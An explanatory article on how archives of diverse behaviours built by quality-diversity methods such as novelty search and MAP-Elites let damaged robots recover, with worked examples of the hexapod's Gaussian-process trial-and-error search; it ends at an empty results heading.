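# Archives of diverse behaviours as a means of recovery when conditions change

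## What does it mean to recover with stored behaviours?

An archive of behaviours is a stored collection of different ways for a machine to do the same job. Most machine learning methods look for one best way, but some robotics researchers keep many, so that a robot whose usual way stops working can try another without relearning from scratch. Researchers have extended the idea from damaged robots to simulated agents that learn continually and, since 2026, to agents built on language models.

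The standard example is a hexapod, a six-legged walking robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) removed one leg from such a robot. Its hand-designed gait stands on three legs while the other three swing forward, so with one leg missing it has only two to stand on at every other step. The robot's speed with this gait fell from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The other five legs still worked, and the robot reached 0.21 metres per second with a different gait from an archive of about 13,000, which the researchers had computed beforehand on a simulated, undamaged robot. The gaits that still worked after the damage were mostly those that had made little use of the missing leg.

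A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. It is often a neural network, but the hexapod's was a set of 36 numbers that fixed how each joint swung. Fitness is a score for how well a policy does its task, which for the hexapod was walking speed. A behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises how the policy behaves, regardless of its score. The hexapod's descriptor had six numbers, one for the share of time each leg spent on the ground. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-legged example in which 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3 describes a gait with the left feet down 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, which is probably a limp.

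An archive holds many policies, each stored with its descriptor and its fitness. (Many papers call it a repertoire or a map.) The search methods that fill archives are called quality-diversity methods, because they look for policies that differ from one another and that each perform well compared with similar policies. MAP-Elites, the method behind the hexapod's archive, divides the space of descriptors into a grid and keeps the best policy found for each cell, called an elite. The descriptor matters as much as the fitness, because two gaits can be equally fast on the intact robot while only one of them is still fast after it loses a leg.

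### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of an agent's training or testing and those it now meets. When experimenters impose one on purpose, by unscrewing a leg or altering the friction, it is a perturbation. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make the notion exact for agents that learn from reward. They take one step of interaction, consisting of a state s, an observation o, an action a, the next state s′ and a reward r, and split its probability into factors:

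p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift happens when the process behind at least one factor changes, so new data alone do not make a shift. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new observations without a shift. Changing that rule would be a shift.

An archive's user needs to know whether the old fitness measure still works, because every trial of a stored policy relies on it.

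| What changes | Example | Is the old fitness measure still usable? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's body | A leg breaks or a joint locks | Yes. The recorded speeds are wrong, but speed is still the right thing to measure. |
| The physics of the surroundings | A steeper slope, a slippery floor | Yes, for the same reason. |
| The goal | Saving energy replaces walking fast | No. The records measure the wrong thing, and the search picked its elites by the old score. |
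| What the agent observes | A noisy or misaligned camera | Only if the score does not depend on the faulty sensor. |
| Other agents | A teammate or opponent changes its policy | The formula still applies, but a score holds only for the agents present at the trial. |

Changes to the body and to the physics both alter the dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), so the same command now has a different result. From any one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the dynamics too. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a teammate's new policy alters the effective dynamics even if nothing else in the environment has changed. Unlike a broken leg, which stays broken in the same way, an opponent may keep changing. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) also lists changes in the meaning of actions. When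 the interface changes, the same command has a new effect, which for a stored policy is much like an injury.

The table's "no" for goals has an exception. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm, using the position its hand reached as the descriptor. A new target for that arm means searching a different part of the archive, and the fitness measure need not change. Sensor faults can cause more trouble than the table suggests. The hexapod estimated its own speed with an onboard depth camera, so a camera fault could have corrupted its performance score as well as its images.

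Recovery from one kind of change is poor evidence that an algorithm will recover from another. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world and altered one component after 250 episodes. Of all the changes, the algorithm DQN recovered best from obstacles that began to move, which hurt the algorithm PPO most. Displacing the field of view sharply reduced DQN's performance but only slightly reduced PPO's. These rankings come from five runs in a toy world and may not hold elsewhere, but they differ enough between changes that it is worth asking exactly what changed whenever an algorithm is said to recover.

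### The recovery loop

Recovery from an archive takes five steps, and each rests on assumptions that can fail.

1. Build the archive before deployment. Researchers usually do this in simulation because the search is so long. Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, work out that the hexapod's archive took 40 million evaluations of five seconds each, or 6.3 years of walking on a real robot. (Grillotti and colleagues did without the simulator and trained on five hours of data from a real robot.) This step assumes that some of the stored behaviours will still work after a change that nobody foresaw. Allard and colleagues point out that the assumption can break if the archive is not diverse enough for the task.

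2. Notice the change. The hexapod starts its search when its performance drops, which assumes that the damage affects the current task. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, describe a fault that does not: a motor weakens, but the current policy never uses it, so all the agent's observations look just as they did before. The fault comes to light when a later task needs that motor, and only a deliberate test movement can reveal it sooner. Experiments can leave this step out altogether. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, damages a simulated hexapod at a set moment and does not model detection.

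3. Choose an entry. At the start the agent has only its old records to go on, so they must still carry some information. The hexapod's method also assumes that gaits with similar descriptors suffer in similar ways, which lets one bad trial count against a whole group of them. Size cuts both ways here. Allard and colleagues note that a larger archive may be more diverse but makes the right entry harder to select.

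4. Try it. A trial is one run of a stored policy under the new conditions to measure how well it works there. The agent must be able to score itself, must survive the attempt, and must learn something from a few seconds that holds for longer use. Kim's work starts from the worry that a gait can look good in a test of 0.75 seconds and get worse when the robot keeps walking. Outside the laboratory nobody puts the robot back at the start, either. Each trial begins in whatever posture the last one left.

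5. Keep it or choose again. Cully and colleagues let the robot stop once a gait performs better than 90% of the best performance still predicted for any gait in the archive. Bad trials pull those predictions down, so the bar sinks as the search goes on. What the robot ends up with is roughly the best the archive seems to offer, and that may not be good enough for the job. Nguyen and Huynh provide a way out. Their method computes a cautious lower estimate of what the recovered policy will achieve; with a tolerated error of 10%, it is the predicted average minus three standard deviations. If the estimate falls short of a required minimum, the agent switches to a safe fallback. The guarantee is only as good as the model that makes the prediction.

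### How to measure recovery

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), which studies agents that advise power-grid operators, distinguishes robustness, which is keeping performance up during a disturbance, from resilience, which is getting it back afterwards. Archives mostly help with resilience, because performance has to fall before the search begins, at least in the loop that Cully and colleagues built.

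The obvious measure is the performance regained as a share of the level before the shift, but that share depends on which earlier level is used. The hexapod's 0.21 metres per second on five legs is 88% of the speed the hand-designed gait had reached on six, but only 66% of the 0.32 that the archive's own gaits had reached on the intact robot. Wibowo and colleagues score performance from 0 to 1 and also report the recovery gain, which is the final level minus the lowest level after the shift. Used alone, the gain favours agents whose performance collapses. An agent that falls to 0.1 and climbs to 0.7 gains 0.6, while one that never drops below 0.8 can gain at most 0.2.

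Recovery speed is measured in trials or in time. The damaged hexapod typically needed about eight trials and a little over a minute. Wibowo and colleagues measure the time from the shift until performance has passed its lowest point and reached a preset target. An agent that never reaches it is given the full length of the observation window as its recovery time, so a long time in a results table can mean that the agent never recovered. Tjhay and colleagues combine the depth and duration of the drop in performance by measuring the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) uses a recovery cost, which is the extra work needed to return to acceptable execution relative to the work that remained when the disruption occurred.

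Trying out behaviours can also cause harm. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) observed that the hexapod's method does nothing to stop a robot from trying harmful behaviours. They had a simulated, damaged humanoid crawl as fast as it could, and they recorded its speed and the number of unsafe trials. Their version with safety constraints was faster and had fewer unsafe trials.

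Trials can also lower a robot's performance without being dangerous. Kim gave a simulated hexapod a pool of 24 gaits and up to ten trials, and scored quality of movement from 0 to 1. When a leg's joints locked, the search ended with a gait that scored 0.098 higher than the one the robot already had. Yet the average score over the whole recovery was 0.035 lower than if the robot had kept its old gait. The uncertainty on that difference runs from −0.090 to +0.020, so there may have been no loss. But Kim's explanation is plausible: the old gait still worked fairly well with a locked joint, and the robot had to stop using it during every poor trial. After an amputation, the old gait was nearly useless, so the robot had much less to lose by experimenting.

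### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers who report that an archive lets an agent recover may mean any of three things, each needing different evidence: that the archive contains a behaviour that works under the new conditions, that the agent can find that behaviour in time, or that using the archive works better than other ways of adapting.

The direct way to check whether an archive contains a working behaviour is to run every entry under the new conditions and see how well the best one performs. This is feasible in simulation, but on hardware, 13,000 gaits at five seconds each would mean 18 hours of walking on a damaged robot, and an agent with 18 hours could perhaps learn a new gait from scratch. Finding a working behaviour in time therefore depends on the search and its budget as well as on the contents of the archive.

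Grillotti and colleagues measured separately how well the best stored skill works after damage and how well a search does at picking one. They trained a quadruped to walk in many different ways, then disabled joints or whole legs. In simulation, they ran every stored skill and recorded the best result as an upper bound, then separately let a search pick a skill in a few trials. On the real robot they tested only the search, because running every skill was impractical. They compared their method with DayDreamer, which learns a single gait, and DOMiNiC, which learns eight that must all be close to optimal. The diverse repertoire with its search performed best when the upper joint of a leg failed, but DOMiNiC's few strong gaits did better when whole legs failed. Overall, they report outperforming both methods in five of nine kinds of simulated damage and three of five kinds of real damage, with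 two runs for each real kind.

The method clearly produces diverse gaits, but its record of recovery is mixed. The paper partly attributes this to using one neural network to generate all the skills, so that some of them have similar gaits, rely on the same limbs and fail together. An archive can therefore contain many more entries than real alternatives.

Whether an archive beats other ways of adapting depends on which ones it is compared with. Some methods use no archive. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) presents a recovery algorithm that needs no prior training, for robots that have lost legs, and *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) is a benchmark for soft robots that must adapt to damage without a repertoire. Kim's result with the locked joint is a reason to include doing nothing in the comparison as well. The hexapod's speed of 0.21 metres per second, against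 0.04, shows that its archive contained a usable gait and that the robot found it. Cully and colleagues had to run separate comparisons with other learning algorithms to show that using the archive was the better way to find one.

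## How are diverse behaviours found and stored?

When the hexapod lost a leg, its archive already held the gait that let it walk again on the other five. The methods that find and store such gaits come from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies existing solutions, changes the copies at random (mutation), runs them, and keeps some for the next round. The program usually chooses which to keep by their fitness. Archive methods grew out of evidence that selecting by fitness can work badly, even when the goal is a single good solution.

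### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious fitness score is how close the robot is to the goal at the end of a run. Their harder maze had dead ends that led towards the goal, and the route to the goal passed through areas with much lower scores. If the search keeps the robots that finish closest to the goal, its population soon consists of robots stuck in dead ends. Researchers call such a problem deceptive, because improving the score leads away from the solution.

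Novelty search ignores the score. It describes each robot by the place where it stopped and prefers robots that stopped far from the others. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k closest behaviours, and the experimenter chooses k and the distance measure. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4, the novelty is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, with neighbours at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, has a novelty of only 0.2.

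The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent archive. The search adds a behaviour to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when it is first found. The archive is meant to prevent backtracking. Without it, the population could leave one part of the maze, explore another, and then return to the first, which would count as new again because no member of the population was still there.

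Novelty search can work better than aiming for the goal for two reasons. First, a robot that reaches a new place gets offspring even if that place is further from the goal, so the search keeps intermediate steps that selecting by fitness would discard. Second, there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Many different networks make the robot stop in the same corner, and novelty search counts these as one behaviour. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot that at first can only fall over. Once the search has found a few ways of falling, the robot can only score well for novelty by staying upright for a while, and eventually by walking.

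In 39 of 40 runs in the harder maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal. The same algorithm succeeded in 3 of 40 runs when it selected robots by fitness score and 4 of 40 when it selected them at random, so the fitness score was no better than random selection. In an easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both found a solution in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and fitness-based search about 56,000.

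Novelty search does badly when there are too many easy ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley took two outer walls off the harder maze, so that a robot could wander into the empty space outside, and novelty search then solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. (Fitness solved it in 2.)

The search also depends on which behaviours the descriptor treats as the same. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one, for a descriptor of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Using only the distance to the goal cut its success to 11 of 40 runs, because places equally far from the goal get the same descriptor even when a wall separates them.

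### Competing only with neighbours

A robot's stopping place is an unusually helpful descriptor in a closed maze, because a search that keeps finding new places will eventually find the goal. *Quality Diversity* (2016) uses the term alignment for this property, meaning that new behaviours tend to have higher fitness. Most descriptors that interest researchers are not aligned. A search for robots with new body shapes can produce thousands that never move, and a search for new patterns of foot contact may not produce a fast gait.

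The search therefore needs some pressure towards quality. Adding fitness as a second goal, however, makes every solution compete with every other, and some kinds can never win. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares a cheetah with an ant. The cheetah's body is better suited to speed, but both animals move in interesting ways. If they compete on speed alone, the search discards ants before it has found a good one.

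The method scores each creature on its novelty and on how well it performs relative to its nearest neighbours in descriptor space. Later authors describe a version that uses 15 neighbours. A creature that crawls 3 metres among neighbours that manage 1 or 2 gets a higher performance score than one that covers 8 metres among neighbours that cover 10. The search favours creatures that no other creature beats on one score while at least matching them on the other.

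In a simulation where bodies and controllers evolved together, this local competition produced more kinds of working creature in a single run than competition across the whole population. But Lehman and Stanley state that the best creature it finds is less fit than the best one found by global competition. The population has a fixed size, so searching for new kinds leaves less effort for improving the fastest kind. It is not clear whether an archive for recovery should accept that loss of fitness, because Grillotti and colleagues found that eight near-optimal gaits were better than a diverse repertoire when a robot lost a whole leg.

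### MAP-Elites step by step

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) creates local competition with a much simpler rule, under which a policy competes only with the one already in its cell of the grid. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose a fitness score and a descriptor, and cut each number in the descriptor into intervals. The combinations of intervals are the cells.
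2. Generate some policies at random, run each one, and put it in the cell that its descriptor belongs to. If two land in the same cell, keep the fitter.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its elite, and mutate the copy.
4. Run the mutant and record its fitness and descriptor.
5. Look at the cell the mutant belongs to. If it is empty, store the mutant there. If the mutant is fitter than the occupant, replace the occupant. Otherwise discard the mutant.
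6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

A mutant may land in a different cell from its parent. Nobody can choose the cell in advance, because the only way to find out a policy's descriptor is to run the policy.

Take a four-legged robot whose descriptor has two numbers, the share of time its left feet and its right feet spend on the ground. With three intervals for each there are nine cells. Suppose that the random start has filled five of them with these speeds in metres per second:

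| | Left feet low | Left feet middle | Left feet high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right feet high** | empty | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Right feet middle** | 0.05 | 0.20 | empty |
| **Right feet low** | empty | empty | 0.08 |

The algorithm picks the 0.20 gait and mutates it. The mutant keeps its left feet down for longer, so it belongs in the cell at the right of the middle row. It walks at only 0.07, but the algorithm stores it because the cell is empty.

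Next the algorithm happens to pick that slow new gait. Its mutant lifts the right feet more, belongs in the cell below, and walks at 0.15. The gait stored there walks at 0.08, so the mutant replaces it.

Finally, a mutant of the 0.12 gait lands in the centre cell at a speed of 0.18. It is faster than every stored gait except one, but that one occupies its cell, and the algorithm discards it. The grid now looks like this:

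| | Left feet low | Left feet middle | Left feet high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right feet high** | empty | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Right feet middle** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| **Right feet low** | empty | empty | 0.15 |

The 0.15 gait descends from a slow one that an ordinary search for speed would have discarded. Mouret and Clune observed the same thing on a large scale when they traced the ancestors of four elites in one of their experiments. Most parents were fairly close to their offspring in the grid, but the full lines of descent passed through distant regions.

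### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers usually summarise how good an archive is. One is coverage, the share of cells that hold an elite. In the example, it rises from 5/9 (56%) to 6/9 (67%). Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) also divide by all the cells in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, whereas Mouret and Clune divide by only the cells that can be filled. If the robot cannot walk with both pairs of feet mostly in the air, the bottom left cell will always be empty, and coverage by Mouret and Clune's definition is 6/8 (75%).

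The QD-score, which *Quality Diversity* introduced, is the sum of the elites' fitness over all filled cells:

QD-score = Σ (fitness of the elite in cell c), over every filled cell c

The total starts at 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.55. The first mutant adds 0.07, raising it to 0.62. The second replaces 0.08 with 0.15, raising it to 0.69, and the third changes nothing. The fastest gait's speed stays at 0.20 throughout, so someone who looked only at the best result would think the search had achieved nothing.

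A high QD-score does not guarantee good gaits. Nine gaits that all crawl at 0.08 would fill the grid and score 0.72, more than the archive above. The score also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the grid, so scores from different grids are not comparable. A more basic problem for recovery is that both measures describe the archive under the conditions in which the search ran, so they don't show how many elites would still walk after a leg broke.

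### How well MAP-Elites searches

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a search for fitness alone, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling on a pattern-recognition task for small neural networks. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better solutions for them. It even found better single solutions than the search for fitness alone, probably because the task was deceptive.

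The results with simulated soft robots were more mixed. MAP-Elites covered far more of the grid, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster, and in the cells that each method filled, its robots fell further short of the best known for those cells. It had spread the same number of evaluations over many more cells. An archive built for recovery with few evaluations can therefore contain many poorly optimised entries. The authors called all these data preliminary and warned against drawing firm conclusions from them. Cully and colleagues' work with a damaged hexapod is still the stronger evidence that the algorithm is useful for recovery.

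Results differ on whether favouring some parents over others improves the search. MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly, and when Mouret and Clune tried favouring certain cells, such as those with empty neighbours, the results were no better. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) later introduced a "curiosity score", which favours parents whose offspring have tended to be added to the archive, and reported better results than existing methods.

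### Two kinds of archive

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both keep something called an archive, but only the one that MAP-Elites builds is meant for deployment.

The archive in novelty search records where the search has been. A behaviour is added because it was unusual at the time, however bad it was at the task, and no better version replaces it later. The novelty score needs only the stored descriptors, so a program could delete the policies and the search would run the same way. Lehman and Stanley also tried limiting the archive to 250 entries, with each new entry overwriting the oldest, and the search still solved the harder maze in all 40 runs. Losing old entries did not harm the search, but a damaged robot might have needed one of them to recover.

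An archive of elites holds policies that a robot can run, and it improves as better ones displace them. In MAP-Elites it steers the search as well, because every parent comes from it. (That arrangement relies on the recorded fitness staying true; if conditions change during the search, as Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024) note in *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search*, outdated elites can hinder it.)

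Finding behaviours and storing them can also be separate jobs. For their comparisons, Mouret and Clune took every solution that the rival methods had evaluated and kept the best one for each cell. Any search can fill an archive of elites in this way, even if the search itself doesn't use the archive. The archive doesn't need a grid either. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* uses collections without cells, structured like the archive in novelty search.

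### Better ways to make new policies

Random mutation works for the hexapod's 36 numbers but much less well for a neural network with thousands of weights, where most random changes make the policy worse or useless. Two widely used methods keep the MAP-Elites grid but change how the search produces candidates.

CMA-ME draws candidate solutions from a probability distribution and updates it after each batch. The distribution's mean is the point around which candidates cluster, and its covariance matrix sets how widely they vary in each direction and which of their parameters tend to change together. Each update shifts the distribution towards candidates that filled an empty cell or improved on an elite. For example, if longer strides helped only when the knees also bent more, later candidates would tend to have both. CMA-ME runs several of these distributions, called emitters, side by side.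 Its first tests, on mathematical functions and a card game, measured archive quality rather than recovery.

PGA-MAP-Elites, or PGA-ME, uses reinforcement learning to improve some of the candidates. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward an action will eventually bring. The gradient of that prediction shows how to change a policy's weights so that its actions score higher. The search produces part of each batch with these gradient steps and the rest with random variation, since gradient steps alone would push every policy towards the same high-scoring behaviour. The original experiments used simulated walking and again measured the archive. Bendib and colleagues point out that the method depends on a well-trained critic, and that a critic learns little when rewards are rare or misleading. Novelty search was designed for these deceptive problems. Later versions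 of PGA-ME, such as DCG-ME, also give the critic a target descriptor, so that the gradient points towards a particular kind of behaviour as well as a higher score.

### Leaving the descriptor to the machine

In all these methods, a person decides which numbers describe a behaviour. AURORA, which Cully introduced and later developed with Grillotti, learns this descriptor instead. The robot records sensor data during each run, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, reduces the record to a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. As the archive grows, the algorithm retrains the autoencoder on the new behaviours. Retraining changes all the old descriptors, so the algorithm has to sort the archive again.

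With AURORA, users do not need to know in advance which differences between behaviours matter. Tests of such methods typically measure how much of a known behaviour space the archive covers. Neither this coverage nor the reconstruction error shows whether the learned behaviour descriptors separate gaits that fail together from gaits that do not.

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", does without a descriptor and without fitness. It trains a single policy network that receives a skill number z along with its observations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from the state s which skill is running. The reward at each step is

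r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With ten equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the reward is log(0.1/0.1) = 0. If it gives the correct skill a probability of one half, the reward is log 5, or about 1.6, and if it is certain, log 10, or about 2.3. Averaged over skills and states, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between them, which is the amount that knowing the state tells an observer about the skill.

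DIAYN produces skills that are easy to tell apart, but this is less than an archive of elites provides, because nothing in the reward requires a skill to be useful. Ten ways of lying on the ground in different positions could earn the full reward of 2.3. DIAYN has no cells in which skills compete, so someone who wants a fast gait must run the skills and see which of them walk. "Diversity Is All You Need" tested the method on learning new tasks faster, combining skills, and imitating an expert, but not on recovering from damage.

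### Archives without cells

Grids become impractical when descriptors are long. With five intervals per number, a descriptor of two numbers gives 25 cells, one of six gives 15,625, and one of twelve gives about 244 million. A common remedy is to fix the number of cells and spread them evenly through the space. But Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, observe that the cells then become so large that a small change to a policy rarely moves it into a new cell.

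They remove the cells. In their soft version of quality-diversity, a policy counts fully at its own descriptor and less and less at points further away. The value at any point b of descriptor space is that of the best policy for that point after the discount for distance:

v(b) = maxₙ fₙ · exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

Here fₙ and bₙ are the fitness and descriptor of policy n, and σ sets how quickly its influence fades. Adding up v(b) over the whole space gives the soft QD-score. That sum is hard to compute, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation that never exceeds it (apart from a constant factor):

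Σ fₙ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The second sum runs over pairs of policies, and γ is another width. Two policies that each have a fitness of 0.8 and behave identically contribute 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8, the same as one of them alone. They contribute about 1.31 if their behaviours are a distance γ apart, and nearly 1.6 if they are far apart. The formula therefore favours higher fitness and pushes similar policies apart. SQUAD computes this push only from each policy's nearest neighbours, much as novelty search does.

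Hedayatian and Nikolaidis report that SQUAD is competitive with leading methods and handles long descriptors better. They tested it on three benchmarks: a mathematical function, reconstructing a picture from circles, and generating images. The results are therefore not direct evidence about robots. SQUAD also needs a formula for how fitness and descriptor change with every parameter, which is not available for a walking robot.

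*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its method, RePPO, trains a small population of policies together. Each policy receives the usual task reward plus a reward for moving its behaviour away from that of good policies nearby.

The exact mathematics had an awkward consequence. The weight on policy k's task reward comes out as

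W = 1 − ½ Σ √(fᵢ / fₖ) · exp(−‖bₖ − bᵢ‖² / ℓ²)

where ℓ is the width of the interaction and the sum runs over the other policies. Consider a policy with a fitness of 0.1 that behaves almost like one with 0.8. Its weight is about 1 − ½√8, or −0.41, and a negative weight means that training makes the policy worse at its task. The researchers found that this drove policies into degenerate behaviour from which they could not easily recover, so RePPO fixes the weight at one.

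RePPO's experiments cover simulated locomotion, Atari games and fine-tuning language models on mathematics. In the tasks where policies learned directly from pixels, it matched the standard algorithm PPO in quality and produced much more diversity. The experiments again tested the policies as trained, without damage.

### Searching inside a pretrained model

Bendib and colleagues keep the grid but search over an input to a behavioural foundation model instead of a network's weights. Such a model is a network that researchers train once, on a large collection of recorded behaviour without rewards. It takes a list of numbers, z, as an extra input, and different lists produce different behaviours. Bendib and colleagues freeze the network and run MAP-Elites or CMA-ME on z. In their experiments z has 50 numbers, whereas the usual methods had to search networks with more than 16,000 weights between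 the two hidden layers alone.

The model also offers a cheap substitute for the gradient steps of PGA-ME. It comes with learned features φ(s) that summarise a state s. Given the rewards r(s) that earlier runs collected, a least-squares fit gives the z that should suit the task best:

z* = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s) r(s)]

Half of the new candidates come from moving an elite 2% of the way towards z*, and the other half from random mutation. Moving every elite all the way to z* would leave the archive with one behaviour.

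They tested the method on 18 tasks in four simulated environments, with a grid of 2,500 cells and 200,000 evaluations per run. It did modestly better than conventional methods on walking and running tasks with frequent rewards. On mazes and object handling with rare rewards, the conventional methods scored close to zero, while the new method filled much of the grid with good policies. One of the conventional methods started from policies trained on the same recorded data, so access to those data alone does not explain the difference.

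Bendib and colleagues mention damage recovery as a reason to build archives, but none of the four questions their experiments were designed to answer concerns it. Testing it would be useful because every entry in their archive is the same network with a different z, and Grillotti and colleagues partly blamed this arrangement for their own mixed results after damage. The new archives may have the same weakness, however many cells they fill.

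*Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes policies differ in how they learn. Each candidate has its own critic, its own store of past experience and its own mask, which switches off part of its network. The archive favours candidates that differ in these respects as well as in behaviour. On simulated robots, the method produced archives with high coverage and QD-scores.

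They also ran a test closer to deployment. They froze the finished archive, changed the requirements on behaviour, and found that the archive held policies that met the new ones. But the robot was intact, so the stored fitness and descriptors were still correct and they could choose a policy from the records. Damage also makes the records inaccurate, so the robot has to work out which ones it can still rely on.

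## How does a damaged robot pick a behaviour that still works?

A hexapod that has just lost a leg must walk to correct the speeds recorded in its archive. Each trial takes about eight seconds, so the robot has to use each one to learn about the thousands of gaits it has not tried. Cully and colleagues call their method Intelligent Trial and Error. They published it in *Nature* in 2015, and researchers were still building on it ten years later.

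The robot needs only a measurement of its own speed to find a behaviour that still works, and it never finds out what is broken. *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, a page hosted by the French computer science laboratory Loria, compares this to a person who finds a way to limp on a painful knee without knowing what is wrong with it. The user decides in advance how large a drop in speed should start the search.

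### Predicting the speed of untried gaits

The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. Such a model normally starts with the same guess for everything. Cully and colleagues start it with the archive's simulated speeds instead, and it then learns how far those speeds are from the ones the robot measures. After t trials, the prediction for a gait with descriptor x is

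μₜ(x) = P(x) + kᵀ K⁻¹ (m − p)

P(x) is the speed stored in the archive for gait x. The list m holds the speeds the robot has measured so far, and p holds the archive's speeds for the same gaits, so m − p is the list of errors. The list k holds the correlation between x and each gait already tried, which sets how much the error for that gait should change the prediction for x. K is a table of the correlations among the tried gaits, with a small allowance for measurement noise. Its inverse prevents double counting of similar trials, so two bad trials of almost identical gaits lower the predictions for their neighbours only slightly more than one bad trial would.

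The uncertainty comes from the same correlations:

σₜ²(x) = 1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

It is close to 1 for a gait quite unlike any tried so far, and close to 0 for one the robot has just tested.

The correlation between two gaits depends only on the distance d between their descriptors:

k(d) = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/3ρ²) · exp(−√5·d/ρ)

This formula, the Matérn kernel, gives a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on ρ, which was 0.4 for the hexapod. Suppose two gaits use five legs identically, but the sixth leg is on the ground 25% of the time in one gait and 50% in the other. Then d is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.75. If the difference is 50 percentage points, the correlation falls to 0.39. If the sixth leg is always on the ground in one gait and never in the other, the correlation is 0.06.

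A larger ρ makes the search faster but riskier. At 0.4, one trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10% of the archive, and at 0.8 for about 80%. When Cully and colleagues raised ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 in simulation, the median final speed fell from 0.25 to 0.22 metres per second, because a few failed trials could make the search skip regions that still held good gaits. But with ρ below 0.25, the search rarely finished within 20 trials. They tuned ρ on simulated robots that had lost one leg, an injury also tested in their main experiment, so the setting suits at least that injury.

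The kernel treats all six legs alike. After several failures the model can predict that gaits close to the failed ones are slow, but it cannot represent that the middle left leg is useless. A gait that relies on the same broken leg but moves the other five differently may keep its high predicted speed until the robot tries it.

### Choosing the next trial

The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of

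μₜ(x) + κ · σₜ(x)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so the robot sometimes tries a gait because it has little information about that part of the archive. Cully and colleagues set the bonus's weight, κ, to only 0.05 for the hexapod because most of the exploring had already happened in simulation.

The search stops under the 90% rule described earlier, which in these symbols is

max(m) ≥ 0.9 · max μₜ(x)

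where max(m) is the fastest speed measured so far. The robot then keeps the fastest gait it has tried. If 20 trials pass without meeting this condition, the search ends anyway, which happened in 2 of the 240 main runs.

An example with three gaits shows how the formulas work together. The archived speeds are 0.32 metres per second for A, 0.30 for B and 0.24 for C. A has a correlation of 0.8 with B and 0.1 with C. At the start all three speeds are equally uncertain, so the robot tries A, the fastest in the archive. But A uses the broken leg, so the robot reaches only 0.04 metres per second, an error of −0.28.

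If we ignore noise, the prediction for B falls by 0.8 × 0.28 to about 0.08, and the prediction for C falls by 0.1 × 0.28 to about 0.21.

| Gait | Speed in the archive | Prediction after trying A | Uncertainty σ | Score with κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

The best measured speed, 0.04, is far below 90% of 0.21, so the search continues with C. A robot that tried gaits in order of recorded speed would have tried B next and probably wasted a trial. If C reaches 0.20, no other gait has a higher predicted speed, and the search ends after two trials.

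### Results on the real robot

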